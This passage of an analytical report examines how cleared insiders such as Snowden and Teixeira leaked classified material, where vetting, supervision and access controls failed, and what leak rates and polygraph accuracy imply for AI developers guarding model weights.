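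These lapses broke the basic rules of a Top Secret investigation, in which investigators are supposed to find acquaintances the applicant did not name. It is less clear that Snowden would have lost his clearance after a proper investigation. The Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Mishandled NSA Leaker's Background Check* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which read Montoya's findings as showing that no single error amounted to a missed red flag, but that a properly conducted check "might have limited Mr. Snowden's career ambitions". His CIA supervisors would have described a junior technician who argued with his superiors and ignored orders. An adjudicator might have refused him for that, or might have attributed it to immaturity, since he was in his mid-twenties.

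### USIS and the missing quality reviews

The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS released at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 per cent of its cases, without the quality review its contracts required.

USIS's contracts required its reviewers to read every investigator's report and send back any that needed more work. OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 per case, most of it when USIS released the file, so unread reports delayed the firm's income. According to the complaint, managers told staff to "dump" these reports to meet revenue targets, and one employee wrote in an email that he had "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish." Staff used a program to mark large batches as reviewed, starting with the simplest cases.

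OPM noticed in April 2011 that USIS had marked many reports as reviewed although nobody there had opened them. USIS blamed software faults. It had collected $11.7 million in bonuses for the previous three years. Under a separate contract, USIS did the final review of some investigations, including some it had carried out itself, before they went to the agencies that had ordered them.

The firm and its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that the claims remained allegations and that nobody had determined liability.

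The lawsuit does not show that USIS skipped the review of Snowden's file. His reinvestigation fell within the period the lawsuit covers, but Raymond reported for Reuters that the suit was separate from issues involving the firm's work on Snowden. The complaint also concerns missing reviews, not missing interviews, so many of the 665,000 investigations may have been sound. The lawsuit does reveal a weakness in paying for vetting per investigation, because the buyer sees only the finished file. An AI developer that hired a firm on the same terms would need to inspect a sample of the work itself.

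### How Snowden copied the documents

Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 to work as a systems administrator, a technician who keeps computers running and can therefore open files that ordinary users cannot. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers. He began downloading documents in bulk on 12 July 2012.

None of Snowden's methods required advanced skill, according to the House Intelligence Committee. He first used two common programs for downloading web pages in bulk that the NSA provided to administrators. He then used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal drives. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which gave him access to files he could not open with his own. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

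The NSA's systems raised no alarm about the volume of data Snowden moved, because moving large volumes was his job. Getting the files out of the building was harder, since the NSA recorded what users did on standard desktop computers. In August 2012 he asked for a desktop computer that ran a virtual machine hosted on a server. Many employees in Hawaii already had this setup, so he needed no special approval, and it gave him a way around the controls.

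In March 2013 Snowden moved to the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst and gained access to more documents. His new desk lacked the setup he had been using to copy files, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to copy them, although his new job gave him no reason to be there.

### Who noticed, and what exposed him

In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fit his duties, and the matter went no further. This was the best chance anyone had to catch him, because the question was about the copying itself.

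The other signs were weaker, because every large organisation has employees who show them and almost none of those employees steal secrets. Snowden was often late, and colleagues found him arrogant and withdrawn. In June 2012 he installed a software update that crashed several servers, and when a manager sent round a sarcastic email about it, he copied his reply to an executive several levels higher. His employer's NSA contact reprimanded him.

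Snowden tried to reach the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012. On 15 May 2013 he asked for two weeks' leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. By then he had been copying documents for about ten months. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, when he did not return to work, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day Greenwald published his first article based on the documents. The government learned of the copying from the press, and Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June.

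By the government's count he removed about 1.5 million documents, of which journalists had published or cited less than a tenth of one per cent by August 2016. The committee concluded that three fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the number he took, or stopped him altogether:

- automatic detection of bulk-downloading programs
- disabling USB drives and discs on computers whose users did not need them
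- requiring two people to transfer data to such devices

### Was Snowden a whistleblower?

The committee says Snowden was not a whistleblower. In law, a whistleblower on classified matters has to go to an authorised official or to Congress, and Snowden went to journalists. The committee found no evidence that he had raised concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance with any official. It also stresses that he started his mass downloads only weeks after an argument over a software update, and says he had a long record of exaggeration.

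Snowden gives a different account. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had taken his concerns to more than ten NSA officials, and he argues that contractors like him had no real protection against retaliation. He has said his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied to Congress that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

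Two federal appeals court rulings support the view of Snowden's supporters that he revealed real wrongdoing. In 2015, one court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records that he exposed, and Congress ended the programme that year. In 2020, another court found that the programme had been illegal. However, the rulings cover only one of the programmes in the documents he took. The committee says that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy and concerned military and intelligence work.

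Snowden's defenders also attack the committee's review. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics reject the review's conclusions. An essay on Common Dreams (2016) calls the summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest". Some of this criticism is reasonable. The committee lists Snowden's claim to a high-school equivalency diploma among his lies, but concedes in a footnote that one of his associates claims to have seen records of the diploma. It also admits that the 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and relies on other rules to argue that he was protected from them.

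The committee's strongest evidence is that Snowden started downloading eight months before Clapper testified, so the testimony cannot have prompted him to start. But a colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, which suggests that his objections were older than the quarrel in Hawaii. A colleague in Hawaii, however, remembered him having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

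The dispute over Snowden's motive matters for vetting because it affects what an investigator could have found. If he acted out of resentment at his managers, an investigator could have interviewed his former CIA supervisors, who knew of similar trouble. If he acted on conscience, an investigator would have had to find the few people he had told about his doubts, and then decide whether a common political opinion made him a risk.

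### Teixeira's school record and his clearance

Teixeira enlisted in the Air National Guard in September 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance with SCI access in 2021, when he was 19. According to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024), he was a "cyber transport systems specialist", meaning he helped maintain communications networks at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod.

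Prosecutors told the court in April 2023 that Teixeira's high school had suspended him in March 2018, after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and making racial threats. Local police then refused him a firearms card because of those remarks. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust with the US government as a reason to trust him with a gun.

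Teixeira's school and his hometown police knew about the threats before he was cleared, and a Tier 5 investigator is supposed to check police records. Either investigators missed the incident, or officials considered it and cleared him anyway. Officials would have had some grounds for doing so, because adjudicators must consider a person's age at the time and how likely the conduct is to recur, and Teixeira was 16 when he made the remarks. But the incident was only three years old, and the guidelines require adjudicators to resolve doubts against the applicant.

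Talk of violence at school is also a poor predictor of leaking. Teixeira's threats might have justified rejecting him as unstable, which would have prevented the leak. But no investigator could have foreseen from them that he would share intelligence reports with his online friends.

### What Teixeira could read, and who noticed

Teixeira needed a high clearance because he worked on networks that carried Top Secret intelligence. He had no need to read the intelligence, but nothing on the network stopped him. The Air Force's inspector general investigated his unit, and the service published the findings in December 2023 (the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*). They describe a night shift of three people who often worked alone for hours, with nobody monitoring what they printed. The unit had also encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that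 they would understand why their work mattered, which blurred the distinction between what they could see and what they needed to know.

Supervisors caught Teixeira several times, according to memos that prosecutors filed in court, but he kept his access each time. In September 2022 someone saw him take notes on classified intelligence and apparently put them in his pocket. The next month, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, a supervisor ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. On 30 January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

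The Air Force said in a statement reported by Stars and Stripes (2023) that members of Teixeira's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and did not respond properly. Some people knew of only one incident. Task & Purpose reports that three knew they had to report what they had seen and deliberately did not. The inspector general found that some feared security officials would overreact.

The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was sharing what he read. They may have taken him for an over-curious young airman. But they wrote in memos that he had ignored a direct order about classified information, and a security officer could have suspended his access for that without knowing about the leak.

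The inspector general estimated that full reporting would have ended Teixeira's leak several months earlier. Even a prompt report would not have prevented the leak, because he had begun sharing intelligence in early 2022, months before the first warning.

### How the leak came out, and the sentence

Teixeira posted the material in a closed group on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players. He first typed out what he had read and later posted photographs of printed documents. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* reports that other users copied some of the photographs elsewhere, and that the documents then reached Twitter and spread widely. The press reported the leak on 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira a week later.

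Investigators identified Teixeira quickly because government computers had recorded his activity. The FBI's affidavit cited logs showing that he had opened one of the leaked documents in February, about a day before another user reposted information from it. He had also searched the classified network for the word "leak" on the day the story broke. The government had records that could have exposed him months earlier, but nobody examined them in time.

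Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. In return, prosecutors agreed not to bring further Espionage Act charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). That November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release for sharing hundreds of pages of classified documents (the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*). In March 2025 a court-martial gave him a dishonourable discharge after he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice.

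The Air Force punished 15 members of Teixeira's unit, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, and reassigned the unit's intelligence mission. Those penalties may make supervisors elsewhere more willing to report concerns. They could also encourage people to write less down, since the memos became evidence against the unit.

### What the two cases have in common

Snowden and Teixeira had Top Secret clearances because they maintained computer systems, and both could read the files on them. Agencies find it hard to apply the need-to-know rule to such staff. They can limit an analyst to one subject, but a technician may have to fix any server, so it is easiest to give technicians access to everything.

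Neither man sold what he leaked. Snowden wanted to expose surveillance or, according to the committee, acted on a grievance, while Teixeira wanted to impress and inform his friends. Record checks would have found little in either case, because Snowden's views and Teixeira's closed chat group did not appear in credit files or court databases.

In both cases, the warnings came from people who worked with the leaker. Snowden's colleague asked a good question but accepted the answer. Teixeira's superiors saw him repeat the same behaviour and did not report it fully. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both are famous partly because the leakers made their material public.

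### Other cleared insiders

The table adds ten people, drawn mainly from court records and official inquiries. They are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they don't show how often cleared people leak. That rate also depends on how many cleared people never leak.

| Person and job | What they took or passed on | Apparent motive | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer, arrested 1994 | Identities of Soviet agents working for the US | Money | Inquiry into lost agents, then bank records |
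| Robert Hanssen, FBI agent, arrested 2001 | Intelligence secrets, to Moscow | Mainly money | FBI bought his file from a former Russian officer |
| Chelsea Manning, army analyst, arrested 2010 | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents | Public debate | An online confidant told the authorities |
| Harold Martin, NSA contractor, arrested 2016 | About 50 terabytes of files | Hoarding | Strange messages from his Twitter account |
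| Reality Winner, NSA contractor, arrested 2017 | One report on Russian election interference | Public interest | A news outlet showed officials its copy |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer, sentenced 2024 | The CIA's hacking tools | Grievance | WikiLeaks published the material |
| Korbein Schultz, army analyst, sentenced 2025 | Military documents, to a contact in China | Money | Counterintelligence investigation |
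| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst, sentenced 2025 | Documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran | Unclear | The documents appeared on Telegram |
| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency IT specialist, charged 2025 | Secrets offered to a friendly government | Political disagreement | A tip to the FBI |
| Peter Williams, manager at a defence contractor, pleaded guilty 2025 | At least eight components of hacking tools, to a Russian broker | Money | FBI investigation |

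The ten people in the table only partly fit the pattern. Four acted mainly for money, so Snowden and Teixeira are a poor guide to motive. Technical posts are common, but Ames, Hanssen, Manning, Winner, Schultz and Rahman held other kinds of intelligence jobs.

Access beyond what the job required is more common. Manning's job was to analyse threats in Iraq, but the network also held diplomatic cables from all over the world. Winner, a translator, printed a report unrelated to her assignment. Ames and Hanssen fit this pattern less well because they handled much of what they betrayed in their ordinary work, so stricter need-to-know rules would not have kept it from them.

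Warnings were also common, and agencies often failed to act on them. Ames paid cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary, and a colleague reported his spending years before his arrest. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told the bureau in 1990 that Hanssen had unexplained cash, but the bureau did not follow up. A sergeant wrote memos about Manning's emotional state but did not send them up the chain of command, and Teixeira's supervisors did much the same twelve years later. Hindsight exaggerates how clear such signs were, because nobody counts the employees who showed similar signs and never leaked.

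As far as the public record shows, routine reinvestigations exposed none of the ten. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying, and the FBI never gave Hanssen one. Laatsch worked in the part of his agency that looks for insider threats.

### Insiders who took software

Three of the ten took hacking tools, which resemble model weights more than documents do because whoever receives them can use them.

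Martin took classified material home for about twenty years while he worked for a series of contractors, and he kept his clearance throughout. Prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of the material on. He was still taking files in 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures had prompted the NSA to tighten its security. His last employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, had also employed Snowden.

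Schulte helped write the CIA's hacking tools and had administrator rights on the system that stored them. He fell out with a colleague and then with his managers, who took some of those rights away. In April 2016 he restored his own access and copied a backup of the whole system. The CIA did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017.

The CIA's inquiry blamed weak controls more than weak vetting. Programmers shared administrator passwords, the CIA had no effective limits on removable storage, and nobody monitored user activity on that network. The inquiry concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet. An AI developer might likewise never notice if a thief quietly sold a copy of its model.

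Williams is the most recent of the three and most resembles a commercial thief. He ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole components from its secure network and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million and say he also oversaw its inquiry into stolen tools.

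His case is an imperfect test of American vetting because he is Australian and would not normally have qualified for a US clearance. But he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, which vets its staff heavily. His seniority gave him wide access and authority over the people who might have caught him. A developer would need someone outside the chain of command to review its executives' access.

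### Which failures could better vetting have fixed?

The failures in the two main cases fall into three groups: investigation (what officials learned about the person and passed on to each other), supervision (what people at work did about what they saw), and access control (what the computers allowed).

| Failure | Type | Would better vetting have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators did not speak to Snowden's CIA supervisors | Investigation | Yes, though he might still have kept his clearance |
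| The NSA did not learn of the CIA's entry on Snowden | Investigation | Yes, with a working alert |
| Teixeira's threats at school did not prevent his clearance | Investigation | Possibly, with a stricter decision |
| Snowden's colleagues shared their login credentials | Supervision | No |
| Teixeira's unit did not fully report his conduct | Supervision | No |
| Snowden could copy files to portable devices alone | Access control | No |
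| Teixeira could read and print unrelated intelligence unwatched | Access control | No |

Snowden's case supports better vetting more strongly than Teixeira's. The CIA already knew about Snowden's conduct and at one point refused him access to its systems, so the NSA needed only to receive what the CIA knew. Congress later told intelligence agencies to share such information as close to real time as possible, and continuous vetting should make a similar gap less likely. Even with that information, the NSA would still have had to decide that a capable technician with a poor disciplinary record was not worth the risk.

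Better vetting of Teixeira would have meant judging a teenager more harshly. If adjudicators had refused clearances to everyone suspended from school for violent talk, they would have stopped him but also rejected many recruits who would never have leaked anything.

Among the other ten, better vetting would have had the best chance of catching those who spied for money. A system that compared income with spending might have caught Ames years earlier, and a proper response to the report from Hanssen's brother-in-law might have exposed Hanssen. Better vetting would have had much less effect on Manning, Winner or Schulte, whose motives developed or became dangerous after they had their clearances.

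Access controls work whatever the insider's motive. A rule that two people must approve any transfer to a portable device would have obstructed Snowden whether he was angry, principled or working for Russia. It would not have stopped Teixeira, who printed documents, so his unit would also have needed limits on printing. Determined insiders can get around such rules, as Snowden did when he borrowed colleagues' credentials, but they have to involve other people or take steps that look suspicious.

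Agencies have found these controls hard to put in place even after a major leak. The NSA listed security improvements to make after Snowden's disclosures, but the House Intelligence Committee found that many of them, including some simple ones, were unfinished a year later. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with administrator-level access. Administrators need that access to do their jobs, and every restriction slows their work.

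## How often do cleared people leak, and do stricter checks do better?

Each year, the authorities catch roughly one spy or leaker for every two million Americans with access to classified information. The true rate must be higher, possibly many times higher, because some people get away with it. The government runs stricter programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, but each covers too few people to show whether it prevents more leaks than an ordinary clearance.

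### Counting the known cases

The best public count comes from a database of American spies kept by PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people who spied for foreign governments, leaked to the press or committed related offences, such as illegal exports. Of the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time. Many of the others had an accomplice with access or passed on unclassified information.

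Thirty-seven people in 26 years is 1.4 a year. Dividing by the 2.95 million people who had access in 2019 gives a rate of 0.48 per million per year, which is approximate because the number of cleared people changed over the period. The count includes some people who did no damage, because the authorities intercepted 28 per cent of the 67 before they passed anything on. It leaves out Snowden, who has not stood trial, and anyone who began before 2015 but had not yet been caught.

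Two other counts give similar results. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 for taking Defense Department material. At least 53 held clearances when they began taking it. GAO's *DOD Personnel* reports that courts convicted 80 cleared people of espionage between 1982 and September 1999, including 68 who worked for the Defense Department. About 2.4 million of the department's staff and contractors held clearances in 1998 (GAO, 2000).

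Leaks to the press are much more common than these figures suggest. When an intelligence agency believes that someone has disclosed classified information, it sends the Justice Department a formal notice called a crimes report or referral. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) gives an average of 39 referrals a year from 2009 to 2016. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021) counts 334 from the start of 2017 to September 2020, or about 89 a year.

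| Source and period | Cases per year | Cleared people | Rate per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig, began 1990–2015 | 1.4 | 2.95 million | 0.48 |
| Jaros and colleagues, 1985–2017 | 1.7 | 2.4 million | 0.7 |
| Herbig, began in the 1980s | 5 | about 4 million | 1.3 |
| GAO, Defense Department, 1982–1999 | 3.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |
| Leak referrals, 2009–2016 | 39 | 2.95 million | 13 |
| Leak referrals, 2017–2020 | 89 | 2.95 million | 30 |

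The last two rows assume each referral involves a different cleared person. They probably overstate the number of leakers, because one official may leak many times. However, agencies do not notice or report every leak.

PERSEREC closed on 1 October 2024 (Office of People Analytics, *Personnel Security*), and nobody appears to have published a newer count of cleared spies. Prosecutions have continued, and Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency specialist charged in 2025, pleaded guilty in August 2026 (Cullum, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, 2026). In October the FBI arrested a contractor with a Top Secret clearance and accused him of passing intelligence reports to a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

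The FBI's total is much larger. Its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee in September 2026 that it had made more than 130 counterintelligence arrests in eighteen months, 52 per cent more than in the previous eighteen. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported the figure in *中國威脅》川普政府上任以來逮捕中國間諜人數增加88%* (洪, 2026). The total is not limited to people with clearances, so we cannot use it to update Herbig's rate.

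### From a yearly rate to the chance of a leak

Suppose that each cleared person has a chance p of leaking in any given year. (In the earlier arithmetic, p was the share of applicants who would leak. Here it is the yearly rate among people who have already passed vetting.) The chance that one person gets through a year without leaking is 1 − p. If N people have access for T years, there are N × T person-years in which a leak could happen, and the chance that none does is (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

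1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

For 1,000 people over five years, Herbig's rate gives a chance of 0.24 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of people and the true rate, which could be well above the known rate.

| People with access for five years | Known rate (0.48 per million) | Ten times higher | A hundred times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
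| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |

Leak referrals from 2017 to 2020 ran at about 60 times Herbig's count, so a hundred times the known rate is less extreme than it may sound. Even when the government knows a leak has happened, it rarely finds the person responsible. The Trump administration prosecuted eight people for leaking to the press in those years, about one for every 42 referrals. Herbig cites an even worse record for 2005 to 2009, when agencies referred 153 cases and the Justice Department identified 14 suspects but indicted nobody.

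When the risk is small, it is close to N × p × T, so halving the number of people with access roughly halves the risk. At the highest rate in the table, a developer that cut access from 5,000 people to 50 would reduce its risk from 70 per cent to 1.2 per cent. To get the same reduction from better vetting, it would have to stop about 99 per cent of the leakers who now get through.

The formula assumes that people act independently and are equally likely to leak, and neither assumption is quite true. Some spies recruit friends or relatives, so leaks come in clusters, which slightly lowers the chance of at least one leak for a given rate. The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak matters more, because foreign intelligence services don't choose their targets at random.

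### Does the low rate show that vetting works?

The known record is good for a system that clears about three million people, and it contains few infiltrators. Jaros and colleagues found no sign that 74 of their 83 offenders had chosen their jobs in order to steal. This may be because vetting keeps such people out or discourages them from applying. Glenn Shriver, for example, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers who wanted him to get a job inside the US government. He applied to the CIA, lied during the screening and went to prison without being hired.

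Infiltrators may also be rare because few people try. To measure how many leaks vetting prevents, we would need a comparison group of people who had the same access without being vetted, and no government has created one.

The next best option is to compare Secret clearances with Top Secret ones, which require heavier vetting. Of Herbig's 37 recent offenders, 26 held Top Secret clearances. Based on the number of people with access in 2019, that is a yearly rate of 0.8 known offenders per million people with Top Secret clearances, against 0.25 per million for lower clearances. People who had passed the heavier check were about three times as likely to become known offenders.

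This does not mean that thorough vetting makes people less trustworthy, because Top Secret holders have more valuable information, so foreign services try harder to recruit them and the government watches them more closely. The pattern is also less clear in older data, since only 19 of the 80 convicted spies in GAO's data had Top Secret access. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that heavier vetting lowers the leak rate.

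It also suggests that the average rate over all cleared people is a poor guide to the rate among the most attractive targets. If nine-tenths of the cases came from one-tenth of the workforce, the rate in that tenth would be nine times the average. Most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. Engineers who can copy the weights of a leading AI model would be among the most attractive targets, so a rate well above 0.48 per million is more realistic for them.

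Known cases leave out the people nobody has caught, and some spies last for decades. Eleven of the offenders whom Jaros and colleagues studied were active for more than ten years, and Herbig describes a State Department analyst, Walter Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba for thirty. Herbig's recent offenders lasted roughly three years on average, counting those who never got started as zero. At 1.4 new cases a year, that implies only about four cleared spies at any one time whom the authorities will eventually catch. The number who will never be caught is much more uncertain, and it can't be estimated from the careers of those who were.

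The number of known spies also depends on how hard the government looks for them. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reports that the bureau has moved staff from counterintelligence to violent crime and immigration. If the number falls over the next few years, the only reason may be that fewer agents are looking.

### Why a search for spies produces so many false alarms

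If an employer tests all its staff to find spies, even a fairly accurate test will accuse far more loyal people than spies, because nearly everyone is loyal.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other physical reactions while a person answers questions. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which is higher than the research supports. An examiner can set the test to flag more or fewer people.

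| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the suspicious setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies go free. The general rule is:

share of failures who are spies = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of tested people who are spies, s is the share of spies who fail, and f is the share of loyal people who fail. On the suspicious setting, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16. Because b is so small, the loyal people who fail far outnumber the spies unless f is tiny as well.

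Ten spies in 10,000 is also a high estimate. Even at a hundred times Herbig's rate, 10,000 people would include only about 2.4 leakers over five years. The suspicious setting would then accuse about 830 loyal people for every leaker it caught. An AI developer that tested 500 engineers this way would falsely accuse about 80 of them, and probably none of the 500 would be a spy.

Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases and often solve it by giving a second, more accurate test to everyone who tests positive on the first. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. A new Tier 5 investigation of all 1,606 people who failed would cost about $9.5 million, and the spies among them would probably have passed one already.

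Behavioural warning signs have the same weakness. Jaros and colleagues looked for ten signs drawn from research on preventing violence, and 65 of their 83 offenders had shown at least one. One of the signs, a setback at work, had helped push 20 of them into stealing. But the study has no comparison group of loyal employees, so it can't show how common these signs are among them. If 5 per cent of loyal staff have a serious setback at work in a given year, an employer of 10,000 would have to look into about 500 loyal people that year.

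A warning sign is more useful if loyal people almost never show it. Twenty-one of the 83 had told a friend, relative or colleague what they were doing, and innocent people rarely confess to stealing secrets. An employer would probably gain more by making it easy to report such confessions than by keeping a list of everyone who has missed a promotion.

The clearance guidelines did poorly by this standard. Of the 83 offenders, 81 had broken the rules for protecting secrets, but often that was the crime itself, so it came too late to serve as a warning. Money was the most common motive, shared by 40 offenders, yet only 21 had shown any of the financial problems that adjudicators look for. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the offenders motivated by money were greedy rather than in debt. This weakens the case for credit checks and the case that continuous vetting will catch people who sell secrets.

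### Polygraph-tested access

Some agencies add a polygraph to the ordinary investigation. The CIA and the NSA test their staff, and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, expanded its testing after a spy scare in the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that the department's programme first covered about 800 employees. Congress extended it to 13,000 in 1999 and to about 20,000 a year later. After laboratory staff protested, Congress asked the National Academies to review the science of polygraph testing.

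The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. It called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak", partly because in nearly all the studies examiners asked about a particular event, such as a staged theft. Screening questions are vaguer, so an employee who once mentioned something sensitive at dinner may not know whether the honest answer is yes or no. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the Council's report and found that its conclusions still held.

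The polygraph can also help when people believe that it works, because they may confess, behave better or decide not to apply. The National Research Council thought these effects were probably real. But they depend on the test's reputation, which trained spies have learned not to believe. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985, before she became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She later passed an American polygraph and went on spying until her arrest in 2001.

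Snowden, Schulte and Rahman also worked for agencies that use the polygraph. We cannot tell whether such agencies have a lower leak rate than others, because they keep their workforce sizes secret and hold the information that spies most want. The National Research Council worried most that agencies would trust the polygraph too much and neglect their other defences. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped most routine polygraph screening and kept the test mainly for cases with a specific cause for concern, along with some random tests.

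### Reliability programmes for nuclear work

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear weapons or large quantities of the material used to make them. Each must already hold the department's equivalent of a Top Secret clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, a doctor and a psychologist assess their health, and security officials check their file. People in the program also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who has doubts about someone can take them off sensitive work the same day, and managers investigate afterwards.

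The armed forces have run similar Personnel Reliability Programs for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A commander certifies that each person is dependable and must keep watching for signs such as heavy drinking, family problems or a new prescription. In the late 1970s the services removed several thousand people a year, about 4 or 5 per cent of those enrolled, often for drug or alcohol abuse. By comparison, the Defense Department denied or revoked clearances in 0.22 per cent of the cases it closed in 2021.

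Nearly all the people removed must have been harmless, so these programmes produce many false alarms. The armed forces can tolerate this because removal is less damaging than losing a clearance. Someone going through a divorce can move to other work for a few months and then return. An employer that treats removal as routine can act on weak evidence more easily than an adjudicator whose decision may end someone's career.

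Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon. The reliability programmes may be part of the reason, but so are armed guards, locks and the rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon (two-person integrity). A warhead is also much harder to smuggle out than a file. The record on information leaks is less reassuring. In 1981 the Air Force arrested Christopher Cooke, the deputy commander of a nuclear missile crew, whose job required him to be certified as reliable, for giving secrets to the Soviet embassy.

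The programmes also depend on people reporting their colleagues, which colleagues do not always do. In 2014 the Air Force found that nearly a hundred missile officers at a base in Montana, all of them in the reliability programme, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating. It discovered the cheating by chance, during a drug investigation.

### Bruce Ivins and the rules for dangerous germs

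Biology had no comparable programme in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked for over twenty years at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, shortly before prosecutors planned to charge him.

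No court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after naming Ivins as the sole culprit. A year later the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from his flask but could not prove their origin. Some of his colleagues still doubt that he did it.

Ivins should not have had access to anthrax, whether or not he was guilty. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts read his medical records with a judge's permission and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious mental illness. He had stalked members of a student sorority and burgled its houses, and in 2000 he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified him. He had signed forms that allowed the Army to see his records, but nobody asked for them.

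The polygraph did not help either. Ivins passed one in early 2002 as part of the anthrax investigation, but examiners who reviewed the results years later decided that he had used tricks to beat it. This is another example of the problem that people reinterpret polygraph results once they have a suspect.

After the attacks, Congress required checks on everyone who works with "select agents", the germs and toxins the government considers most dangerous. The FBI searches its databases for a short list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or a court order committing the person to a psychiatric hospital. It does not interview neighbours or read medical files, so the check is lighter than a Tier 5 investigation. Ivins had no conviction and, until the last weeks of his life, no such court order. He kept working with anthrax until late 2007.

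In 2012 the government added stricter rules for anthrax, Ebola and the other agents in its top category. Laboratories must now assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. Ivins had alarmed a counsellor and several colleagues, so a laboratory that did this well might have stopped him. But the rules give each laboratory a lot of freedom, and they would fail just as easily as those for a missile crew if a colleague stayed silent.

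### Is a clearance really the upper bound?

A clearance is not the strictest vetting that exists. The reliability programmes start with one and add medical reviews, drug tests and close supervision. The clearance system also falls well short of what its own rules require. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, compared military databases with the Defense Department's security records, mostly for 2014 to 2017. They looked for incidents that somebody should have reported to security officials:

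| Incident | Share missing from the security record |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Sexual assault allegations | 82–92% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Positive drug tests | 91–98% |

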